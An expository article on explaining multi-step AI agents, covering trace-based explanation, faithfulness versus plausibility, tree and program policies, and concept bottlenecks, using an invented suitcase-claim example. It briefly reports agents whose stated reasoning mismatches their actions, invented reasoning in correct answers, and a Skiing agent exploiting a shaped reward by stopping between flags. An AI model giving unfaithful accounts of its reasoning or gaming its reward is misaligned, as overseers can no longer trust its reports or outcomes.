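# Explaining the decisions of multi-step AI agents: interpretable design, post-hoc explanation and the dispute over what makes an explanation good

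## What has to be explained when an agent acts in steps

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, deciding what to do and acting. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text, connected to tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Others are game players or robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Explaining such an agent means giving a person an account of why it acted as it did. Broadly, developers can either build the agent from parts that a person can read or train an opaque agent and explain it afterwards. Researchers developed most methods for both approaches on models that make a single prediction, but an agent makes a chain of dependent decisions, which raises further questions.

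### The loop and its record

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, divide a basic agent into three modules. A perception module prepares the incoming data, a reasoning module (usually the language model) works out what to do, and an action module carries it out through tools. The result of the action comes back as new data, the agent updates what it holds in memory, and the loop starts again. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write one full run of this loop as a trajectory:

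τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

At each step, an agent in internal state s takes an action a, which can be a tool call, and receives an observation o. The run ends in state sT. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action. The trace is the stored record of the run, including any written reasoning.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used version of the loop for language-model agents. The policy is π(a|c), the probability of action a given the context c, where c contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. Between actions, the model can also produce free text, called thoughts. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context, but every later decision depends on that context, so a thought early in a run can still shape the final action.

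The running example is an invented case in which a company's agent handles a claim for a damaged suitcase in four steps.

| Step | Action | Observation | What the agent adds to its state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a0: open the photo | o0: a picture of the damaged shell | a note that the damage looks like wear |
| 2 | a1: open the customer's message | o1: the shell cracked in transit, the case cost €300 | the customer's account and the price |
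| 3 | a2: look up the claims policy | o2: up to €200 for transit damage, nothing for wear | the two payment rules |
| 4 | a3: refuse the claim | o3: confirmation that the claim is closed | the outcome |

("Claims policy" always means the company's document; "policy" alone means the agent's decision rule.) The input is multimodal because it combines an image with text. Suppose also that the customer is right that the shell cracked in transit, and that the note from step 1 is a mistake.

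### How the questions change

A model that makes one prediction computes y = f(x). If the company had used a plain image classifier, x would be the photo and y the label "wear", and anyone asking for an explanation would mostly want to know which parts of the photo produced the label. This question is well posed because x is complete before f runs, and existing tools can answer it tolerably well. Chaduvula and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two common methods for scoring how much each input feature contributed to an output, on classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they perturbed the data, the ranking of the important features stayed largely the same for a simple linear model (a rank correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). A stable ranking can still be wrong, but it is at least clear what the method is trying to explain.

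In the suitcase run, the input to the decision at step 4 consists of the photo, the message, the claims policy and a note the agent wrote earlier in the run. A scoring method might put nearly all the weight on the words "looks like wear" in that note, and might be right to do so. To explain where those words came from, we then have to ask which earlier step mattered.

One could treat the whole trajectory as a single long input and score all of it at once. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes this as the straightforward adaptation, but argues that methods built for isolated inputs cannot identify when in a run the model's reasoning begins to deviate. Zhu and colleagues raise a different problem, with dividing credit among an agent's parts. SHAP rests on Shapley values, which measure a part's contribution by adding it to every possible combination of the other parts and averaging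 the change in the result. With n parts there are 2^n combinations, and for an agent most of them make no sense, because the planning module has nothing to plan from without perception. The parts work more like factors in a product than like terms in a sum. This is a strong argument against *removing* parts but a weaker one against replacing what a part produced, because an agent whose first note reads "cracked in transit" still runs normally.

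The agent's plan also has to be explained. The four steps in the table could come from an agent that gathers all the evidence and weighs it at the end. They could equally come from an agent that decided the cause of the damage from the photo and went through the rest as a formality. A more detailed message from the customer might have changed the first agent's decision, but could not have changed the second's. The order of the steps does not show which kind of agent took them, and the agent's own words may not either. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play strategic games with hidden information, and recorded each agent's moves, its reasoning about them and its beliefs about its opponents. They report systematic mismatches between the three.

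The last question, what would have changed the outcome, also applies to single predictions, where answering it means finding the smallest change to x that changes y. In a run, the change can be made at any step, and every later step has to be rerun because a different note may lead to a different look-up. If the note at step 1 were corrected, the agent would presumably pay €200. If the price were changed from €300 to €400 instead, the agent should still refuse. Neither result is certain, because π(a|c) is a probability and the same context can produce a different action on the next run. Measuring the effect of the correction therefore requires several runs with it and several without it.

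### A sound step after a wrong one

An explanation of step 4 alone would be that the agent refused the claim because the file records wear and the company pays nothing for wear. Each statement is accurate and the conclusion follows. A supervisor who reads it will find nothing to correct, or will conclude that the claims policy is too strict. The mistake occurred three steps earlier, in the reading of the photo, and no amount of detail about step 4 will reveal it.

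Zhu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a perception error at step t causes no visible trouble at first, then constrains the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and leads to a failure at t+7. They have not measured how often this happens. In such a case, a method that explains the choice at only one of these steps does not explain the failed run.

Chaduvula and colleagues studied runs of an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, on the 50 customer-service tasks of the benchmark TAU-bench Airline. They had a second language model check each trace for six kinds of fault without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's picture of the case drifts away from the facts, best separated failed runs from successful ones. The checker flagged it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Of the runs with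 the flag, 38% succeeded, compared with 74% of those without it. The researchers describe these as slow failures, in which the early steps look reasonable while inconsistencies accumulate. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks, they instead saw fast failures, where a single wrong choice of tool ends the run. The agent succeeded on only two of the 33 tasks there, so the evidence for this contrast is weak.

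I would not lean hard on the airline figures.

These findings are correlations from one small set of runs, and the checker is itself a language model. The percentages also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the paper's own results table counts 28 and 22. Like the suitcase case, though, the findings suggest that the place where a run visibly fails need not be where it went wrong.

A good outcome can also hide a bad step. Yao and colleagues checked 50 of their agent's correct answers by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in 6%. For a model that reasoned in writing but could not look anything up, the share was 14%.

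A complete trace would leave nothing out, but few people could use it. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) gave a language model whole traces to summarise, some of which came to more than 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the instructions included. An explanation of a run therefore has to select parts of the trace, and that selection can mislead the reader.

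### Terms for explanations, applied to the suitcase

An agent, or a part of one, is interpretable by design if a person can read and follow its decision rule. The last step of the suitcase agent could be a written rule: if the cause is wear, pay nothing; if the cause is transit damage, pay the purchase price up to €200. A person could then see why it refused a claim without a separate explanation procedure. The network that turned the photo into the word "wear" would still be opaque, so only step 4 would be interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that claims of inherent interpretability have to be verified. Their example is attention, the weights a language model gives to different words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others questioned whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

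A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate procedure to a trained model without redesigning the model. For the suitcase agent, it might be a heat map over the photo or a sentence that a second model writes about the refusal. It might also be a surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the agent's past decisions. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such explanations can be useful even though they often do not show precisely how a model works. Some researchers prefer readable models because of this limitation.

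Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal at step 4. A global one covers the whole policy, for example "the agent refuses whenever its note on the photo reads 'wear', whatever the customer writes." The company would learn far more from the global explanation but cannot establish it from a single claim. An explanation of a run falls in between, covering more than one decision but much less than the policy. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort methods for agents by what they explain: the features behind a single action, the training experience and rewards that led to the behaviour, or the long-term behaviour itself.

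Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. A second agent could leave exactly the same trace as the first even though its network has learned to refuse every claim above €250, pay the rest and ignore the note about wear. "Refused because the damage is wear" would be equally plausible for both agents but faithful only for the first. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that convincing rationalisations of an agent's behaviour may raise trust without any grounds for it.

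Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is compared with. Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it matches the recorded trace. By that measure, "refused because the damage is wear" is faithful for both suitcase agents, because both records contain the note, but it is not faithful to what happened inside the second agent's network. Unless qualified, "faithfulness" here means the stricter standard, agreement with what produced the decision. Researchers disagree about how to test it and how much of it to require.

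Simulatability is how well a person can predict the system's behaviour, from the model itself or from an explanation of it. Lipton applies the term to the model, and requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The two-line payment rule easily meets this requirement. A claims rulebook with 5,000 clauses would not, even if every clause were in plain English, so Lipton denies that rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for a single prediction. Someone might follow the four clauses that apply to this suitcase without understanding the rulebook.

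The version that starts from an explanation is called forward simulation. People see an input and the explanation, without access to the model, and predict what the model will decide. If they are told that the agent refuses claims for wear and are shown a worn suitcase that cost €100, they will predict a refusal. The first agent refuses this claim but the second pays it, so the explanation is wrong for the second agent, even though it looked good on the old claim.

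### Two opposite uses of "direct"

The literature uses "direct" in conflicting senses. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) uses "direct interpretability" for post-hoc methods that work straight on a trained neural network, and recommends them over models that are readable by construction. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a "directly interpretable" model is one that is itself readable, such as a small decision tree, and post-hoc explanation is the alternative. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to the second usage, describing an agent's policy as "directly learned" in a readable form, as opposed to a surrogate that imitates an opaque one. Milani and colleagues use the word both ways within a few pages, with methods that "directly learn" readable policies in one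 section and methods that "directly generate" explanations of unreadable ones in another.

Readers are most likely to misclassify surrogate models. A decision tree fitted to the suitcase agent's past decisions is post-hoc, because it is fitted after training and doesn't change the agent. Poupart and colleagues nevertheless exclude it from direct interpretability, since it requires extracting a second model, and they discuss such extracted models alongside models that are readable by design. They count a heat map over the photo as direct. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* classifies the heat map as post-hoc and the fitted tree as a directly interpretable model used for post-hoc explanation.

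## Policies written as trees, rules and programs

A tree fitted to a neural network's decisions is a surrogate only while the network keeps making those decisions. If the company switched the network off and let the tree handle claims, the tree would be the agent, and people could read its policy directly. Researchers have built such policies as decision trees, logical rules and short programs. Most older methods train a network and then copy it into readable form. Language models now also write policies directly as code.

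### The suitcase policy as a rule list

The suitcase agent's full policy could look like this. At every step, the agent goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies.

1. If the photo is unopened, open it and note the cause of the damage.
2. If the message is unopened, open it and note the price.
3. If the claims policy is unopened, look it up.
4. If the noted cause is wear, refuse the claim.
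5. If the noted cause is transit damage, pay the price or €200, whichever is lower.
6. Otherwise, pass the claim to an employee.

A person can check every path through six rules. Rules 1 to 3 apply once each, and then one of the other three settles the claim, so the agent always finishes in four steps. Only rule 5 pays out money, and it caps the amount, so the agent cannot pay more than €200 on a claim, whatever the photo or message contains. This small proof covers claims that nobody has submitted yet, unlike a test on old claims.

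The list also shows a fault in the agent, which takes the price from the customer's message but ignores the customer's account of the damage. The table of steps in the original run could not show whether the agent weighed all the evidence or decided from the photo, but the rules show that it decided from the photo. The company can fix the problem by adding a rule that passes a claim to an employee when the photo and the customer disagree.

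The list does not show how the agent decides that a photo shows wear. Rule 1 still depends on the opaque image network, and rules 4 and 5 treat its output as fact. Most of the methods below have the same gap, because they start from named quantities, such as the position of a ball, that another component has extracted.

### VIPER: a tree taught by a network

Few people could write good rules by hand for a running robot, and learning them by trial and error is hard. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a method for optimising tree policies, calls the problem notoriously difficult. A network improves through many tiny adjustments to its weights, whereas a tree changes abruptly when a test or branch appears or disappears.

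In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) get around this by first training a network and then having a tree imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, has the trained network, or teacher, play some games and stores every state with the action the teacher took. A standard procedure then fits a tree of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the ball is below a certain height, to reproduce these actions. Next, the tree plays by itself. Its mistakes take it into states the teacher never visited, so the algorithm finds the actions the teacher would have taken there, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. After a set number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the best tree.

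Up to this point, VIPER follows an older method called DAgger. What it adds is a way of deciding which states matter most if a small tree can't get all of them right. Let V(s) be the total reward the teacher can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The weight of a state is the reward that the worst possible action would cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

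Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples its data so that the probability of drawing a stored state is proportional to w(s). In Pong, the worst move might lose 0.02 points when the ball is far away, since there is time to recover, and a full point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A stored state with the ball at the paddle would then be 50 times as likely to be drawn as one with the ball far away. If the teacher has no Q-function, VIPER replaces the Q-values with the logarithms of the teacher's action probabilities.

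| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. On Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. Later work casts some doubt on this advantage. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees of equal size did about equally well on the original Atari game. One reason they suggest is that their trees can compare two quantities in a single test.

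Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. For simplified Pong, where the physics are known, they used an automated solver to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle, and found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and sometimes missed, although the tree had scored perfectly in play. They found the region where the tree chose badly and added one test at the top to override it. The solver then confirmed, in just under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses.

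Such proofs depend on how accurately the environment is modeled. The cart-pole proof covers ten time steps under simplified physics. The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could only compute how far a state can shift before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

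### Running the tree or only showing it

The solver found a flaw in the tree that the teacher network did not have. The network may have had other flaws, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing. Someone using the tree to explain the network would therefore have warned of a flaw that the network did not have. After the repair, they would have had a proof that applied only to the tree.

If the company runs the tree, the path a claim takes through it is the complete reason for the decision, given the inputs. But if the company keeps using the network to make decisions and shows the tree only as an explanation, that explanation can be right only where the two agree. The company can measure how often they agree by running both on past claims. If they differ on 30 of 1,000 claims, the surrogate tree has an error rate of 3%.

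This figure depends on which claims are in the file. The network described earlier refuses every claim above €250 and ignores wear. If every worn suitcase in the file cost more than €250 and every suitcase damaged in transit cost less, a tree that refuses claims for wear would have an error rate of zero. It would still disagree with the network about a worn suitcase that cost less than €250.

The error rate also counts every disagreement equally. To motivate their weighting, Bastani and colleagues constructed a small decision problem with two simple policies. One differs from the teacher in a single state and earns nothing, while the other differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. A company that wants to run a tree should prefer the policy with the higher reward, even though it would be useless for explaining what the teacher does.

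For the same reason, a similar score is poor evidence that two policies make the same decisions. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) turned ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points, each of which gives an action). On a lunar-landing task, the tree averaged 233 points and the network 149. The higher score is welcome if the tree is going to control the lander, but it also means that the tree does not accurately describe the network's behaviour. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898.

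*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly, without a teacher, and uses that same tree to act. Many earlier methods trained a more complex model and converted it afterwards, which could reduce performance. SYMPOL's trees had an average of 50.5 nodes after pruning, out of a possible 255, and consistently solved cart-pole.

### Programs and logical rules

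A tree of this kind applies one threshold after another to the current state. A program can also do arithmetic and use earlier observations. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. In one program from the paper, the target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration depends on how far the engine speed is from that target, how far off it has been over the last few readings and how quickly it is changing. Engineers have long used this kind of rule, called a PID controller. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors.

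To find it, the researchers wrote a *sketch*, a template that allows if-conditions and PID controllers but leaves the conditions and the numbers open. A search then filled these in by comparing candidate programs with a trained network. Much of the readability therefore came from the people who wrote the sketch. Without a sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

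The program was slower than the network, taking about 62 seconds per lap rather than 54 on the easier track and 2:39 rather than 1:50 on the harder one. But on four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program finished every time and the network always crashed. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the constraints in the sketch.

Reading the program does not show how much each line matters. A version without any conditions was only 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track, even though the if-condition looks like the program's central decision. Some provable facts about the program are also not worth knowing. The researchers proved that the acceleration command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal sensor readings, but noted that the simulator clips the commands anyway.

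Logical rules can refer to objects in general. A rule such as "move away if any enemy is close" covers any number of enemies, whereas an ordinary tree needs separate tests for each. The best-known example is NUDGE (Delfosse and colleagues, 2023), which learns such rules with guidance from a neural network. Kohler and colleagues note that NUDGE depends on building blocks carefully designed by people, and that Delfosse's team had tested it only on toy problems made for the purpose.

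Kohler and colleagues' own method, INTERPRETER, turns trees into Python programs that people can edit. In the submarine game Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for picking them up, and the trained agent seldom brought any to the surface. The researchers added one line telling the submarine to go up once it has a diver on board. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, the program partly followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two had moved together in training. Replacing the paddle with the ball in the code fixed this without retraining. Such repairs are perhaps the best argument for readable policies, since a heat map might have revealed that the agent was watching the wrong object but would not have shown which part of the policy to change.

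### Policies written by language models

In the newer approach, a language model writes a program, the program plays, and the model revises the code based on the results. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete policies for 16 one-player text games. The finished programs are ordinary Python and do not call a language model during play. Their average reward was 0.870 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, a much larger model that chose every move itself. The programs scored higher than GPT-5.2 in three games, lower in five and the same in eight, so their lead in the average comes from a few large wins. The test excluded two-player games because a policy for them often has to reason about the opponent.

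Most of *AutoHarness* concerns a mixed arrangement in which the language model chooses each move and a program it has written rejects illegal ones. In tests on 145 games, the programs let no illegal move through. The suitcase company could use the same arrangement to block any payment above €200 that an opaque agent proposes. This would guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, but it would not explain the agent's individual decisions.

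*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to evolve a 59-line program for the lunar lander. The program divides the descent into three altitude bands. Near the ground, for example, it fires the main engine whenever the lander is falling faster than a fixed speed. It landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a trained network, but its average reward was lower (143.6 against 214). The comparison is weak because it uses the best program from an extended search, and the researchers scored each candidate on ten landings. If the success rates come from those ten landings, the program landed successfully just one more time than the network.

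A simple search can be a better way to find such programs than a language model. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 with a search that builds programs from small pieces. The search did substantially better and ran on a laptop. The coding agent tested far fewer policies and often settled early on a narrow approach, but it was useful for proposing an overall structure whose details the search could then fill in.

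A policy written as code isn't necessarily readable, because a program can contain a neural network. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) uses a coding agent to improve a controller by rewriting its source code, and restricts the agent to explicit rules because it could otherwise write a network. Comments in the code need the same caution as any other explanation. The lander program has a comment that firing the engine ensures a soft touchdown, but the computer ignores comments, so this one could be false without affecting the landing.

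Code can sometimes handle perception too. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a 153-line program that plays a board game from screenshots. It samples the colour at fixed points to work out what is on the board, then simulates the possible moves and picks one. A reader can inspect every line from the pixels to the action. The program depends on the game always drawing its board in the same place and the same colours. Photos of damaged suitcases aren't that regular, so the company would still need a network to interpret them.

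### When every line is clear and the whole is not

VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong has 384 tests, each a simple comparison, and 385 leaves. Bastani and colleagues limited the depth of their Pong trees to 16, so a person could work out any single move in 16 comparisons or fewer. But hardly anyone could read all 385 leaves and then say how the agent plays. Lipton describes this gap between following one prediction and understanding a model. The gap is wider for an agent, which makes a new decision at every step. The half-cheetah tree is also more than twelve times as large as the Pong tree.

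A decision tree can be smaller if its tests can compare two quantities with each other. To check whether the ball is left of the paddle, a tree that tests one quantity at a time has to compare each position with a long series of thresholds, while a tree that can subtract one position from the other needs a single test. Kohler and colleagues used such tests in trees with 64 nodes, which matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games, but not on Tennis or on two of the simulated walking robots.

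Pruning is the other obvious remedy. Ringer and Tokic remove the branches the agent uses least, rerun the tree and restore them if the reward falls too far. Pruning had the following effect in a version of the lunar lander task with continuous controls:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
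| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves surprisingly beats the one with 126, but the rewards vary so much between landings that small differences mean little. The results do suggest that most of the original tree was unnecessary. Pruning by use is riskier where rare cases matter, since a branch for emergencies may hardly ever be used. Ringer and Tokic's check on the reward reveals the loss of such a branch only if an emergency occurs during the test runs.

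### Measuring readability without asking readers

User studies can test how small a policy must be for people to understand it, but they are slow and expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) announced InterpPol, a workshop on this and related problems, in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They asked what makes a policy interpretable, how to compare a tree with a program, and whether metrics or simulated users could replace real users. They considered the lack of agreed definitions the field's biggest challenge.

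A year later, several of the same researchers proposed a partial answer in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), which uses computer measurements in place of human readers. The time it takes to calculate one action stands for the effort of following a single decision, and the size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. The researchers first rewrite every policy as plain Python with each operation spelled out, because otherwise a network could look simple when one command hides thousands of multiplications.

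They applied this to roughly 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, all copied from larger networks. Trees were quicker to follow than networks for a single action, which agrees with earlier user studies. Measured by size, however, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network best balanced readability and reward on the lunar lander, and a tree did on Pong. On Seaquest, where each state has 180 numbers, none of the readable policies reached the target score.

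These measures reflect the amount of computation but not its meaning. If a programmer renamed "cause of damage" to "c" throughout the suitcase rules, the program would take up fewer bytes but be harder to understand. A tree from the earlier paper on INTERPRETER has the same problem. With only five tests, it exactly reproduces an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which is to apply set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. But the tree begins by subtracting the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and checking whether the result is below −17.5. An agronomist confirmed that the tree relies on sensible factors, but few farmers would recognise the rule.

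Ringer and Tokic, who measure trees by their number of leaves, accept that a larger tree with clearer tests may be easier to read than a smaller one, and call for user studies. There is still little evidence from people. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to assess policies for Pong produced by four methods, and INTERPRETER scored highest on every question. The participants rated how understandable the policies were, which doesn't show whether they could predict the agent's next move.

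## Readable concepts between perception and action

Even with a readable policy, the suitcase company needs a neural network to interpret the photos. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities, called concepts, that this network computes before the agent chooses an action. The network f turns the observation o into concepts, c = f(o), and a readable rule g determines the action from the concepts alone, a = g(c). People still can't follow how f works, but they can compare its outputs with the photo.

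### Correcting one concept

In the suitcase agent's rule list, the image network's only output was the cause of the damage. Suppose the company replaces it with a network that outputs three concepts: the probability that the shell has a crack, the amount of seam wear from 0 to 1, and the age of the case. A short rule then determines the cause from these three values.

1. If seam wear is above 0.5 and the case is more than five years old, the cause is wear.
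2. Otherwise, if the probability of a crack is above 0.5, the cause is transit damage.
3. Otherwise, pass the claim to an employee.

| | Network's output | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Crack present | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Seam wear | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Age in years | 7 | 7 |
| Decision | wear, refuse | transit damage, pay €200 |

An employee who looks at the photo notices that the "worn" seam is the shadow of a strap, and lowers the value. Only g has to run again, and the refusal becomes a payment. With the old network, the employee could have overruled the verdict but wouldn't have known what caused it. The correction fixes only this claim, and the network will probably misread the next strap shadow too unless the company collects such corrections and retrains it.

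### Objects, relations and a tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, brought this design to agents that play Atari games. Earlier concept bottlenecks mostly classified images by the properties of single objects, whereas a player also needs to know how objects move relative to each other. Their agents therefore have two layers of concepts:

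s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t

From the latest frames s_t, the agent obtains a list of objects Ω_t, each with its type, current and previous positions, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations Γ_t, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. The researchers trained a small neural network over 20 million frames to choose the action a_t, then converted it into a decision tree with VIPER.

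A person can guide such an agent by deleting concepts that should not matter, such as colours in Pong, or using concepts to define extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues compared guided and unguided versions of this agent with ordinary deep agents, which learn directly from the screen.

| Game | Concepts, unguided | Concepts, guided | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
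| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The paper describes the concept agents as at least on par with deep agents on every game, but this isn't quite true of the guided agent in Boxing. The guided agents also had extra rewards on Kangaroo and Skiing, so the unguided column gives the fairer comparison. Even in that column, the concept agents' large leads on Asterix and Kangaroo may be partly due to the version of the games used. On an older version, deep agents scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo, but the paper has no concept-agent scores for that version.

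The extra rewards were easy to write but sometimes hard to get right. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they added a reward for speed.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues read the tree's decision for one position in Pong and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

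To test this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The concept agent and the deep agents all dropped to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents' decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seems a sensible basis for playing Pong. The maps may have highlighted the right objects, but they could not show how the agents used them.

The tree gave reason to suspect the fault, which tests in the altered game then confirmed. For the deep agents, all the evidence comes from the altered game, because nobody could read their policies. A good enough test might therefore have revealed the fault without any concepts, but someone would first have had to think of hiding the opponent.

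Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the fault. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. Kohler and colleagues repaired the same fault by editing a program.

### Adding learned perception

In these experiments the object positions came from the game's memory and were almost perfect. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, call the comparison with deep agents unfair, since deep agents have to work from pixels. They built a version in which one network learns to find the objects without labels, and if-then rules extracted from a second network choose the action.

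| Game | Rules, objects from memory | Rules, learned objects | Deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | 91.2 | 51.8 | 90.3 |

Learned perception lowered the score slightly in Pong and by almost half in Boxing. Each row of the table shows whichever of the four set-ups tested did best with learned objects, and the other three lost on average at Pong. In Skiing, which was used only to test perception, the network classified many trees as the player. Even a clearly written rule about the player's position would then often refer to a tree.

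*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing which concepts an agent should use. The researchers deliberately undertrained some agents and then corrected a random subset of the concepts during play. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the corrected agents did 87% better with the method's concepts than with any alternative choice. The advantage was 40% in cart-pole, but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

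Agents can also discover their own concepts, which saves labelling but leaves people to work out what the concepts mean. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns each position to a numbered concept. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo, but only 51.8% when the researchers replaced its moves with random ones wherever concept 16 was active, about 15% of positions. This shows that those positions matter but does little to explain what concept 16 is. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) goes further by matching concepts to events in a combat game. One concept's activation falls as a particular enemy moves away and drops sharply when that enemy dies. Forcing any of three other concepts to a fixed value reduced the win rate from 100% to between 0% and 70%, although each figure comes from only ten games.

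None of this shows that the concepts help people. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, calls studies with people the most pressing next step.

Shortcuts like the one in Pong also occur in vision-language-action models, networks that take images and an instruction and output movements, such as a robot's. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without the instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, and one trained with them in 47.8%. The scenes resembled the training data so closely that the task could usually be inferred from the image alone. The instructions were therefore barely necessary, but the second model may still have used them. A concept layer with an entry for the requested object would make it easier to check whether it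 did. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports concepts such as "slow" inside such models, but the researchers found them after training rather than building them in.

### Keeping the photo and the message apart

A customer whose claim fails may want to know whether the photo or the message counted against them. Some models keep these contributions separate by design. MultiModN, which Swamy (2025) presents in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, has a module for each kind of input. The modules run one after another and update a shared state, and the model can make a prediction after each update. If p_0 is the prediction before any input and p_i the prediction after module i, the final prediction is

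p_n = p_0 + (p_1 − p_0) + ... + (p_n − p_{n−1})

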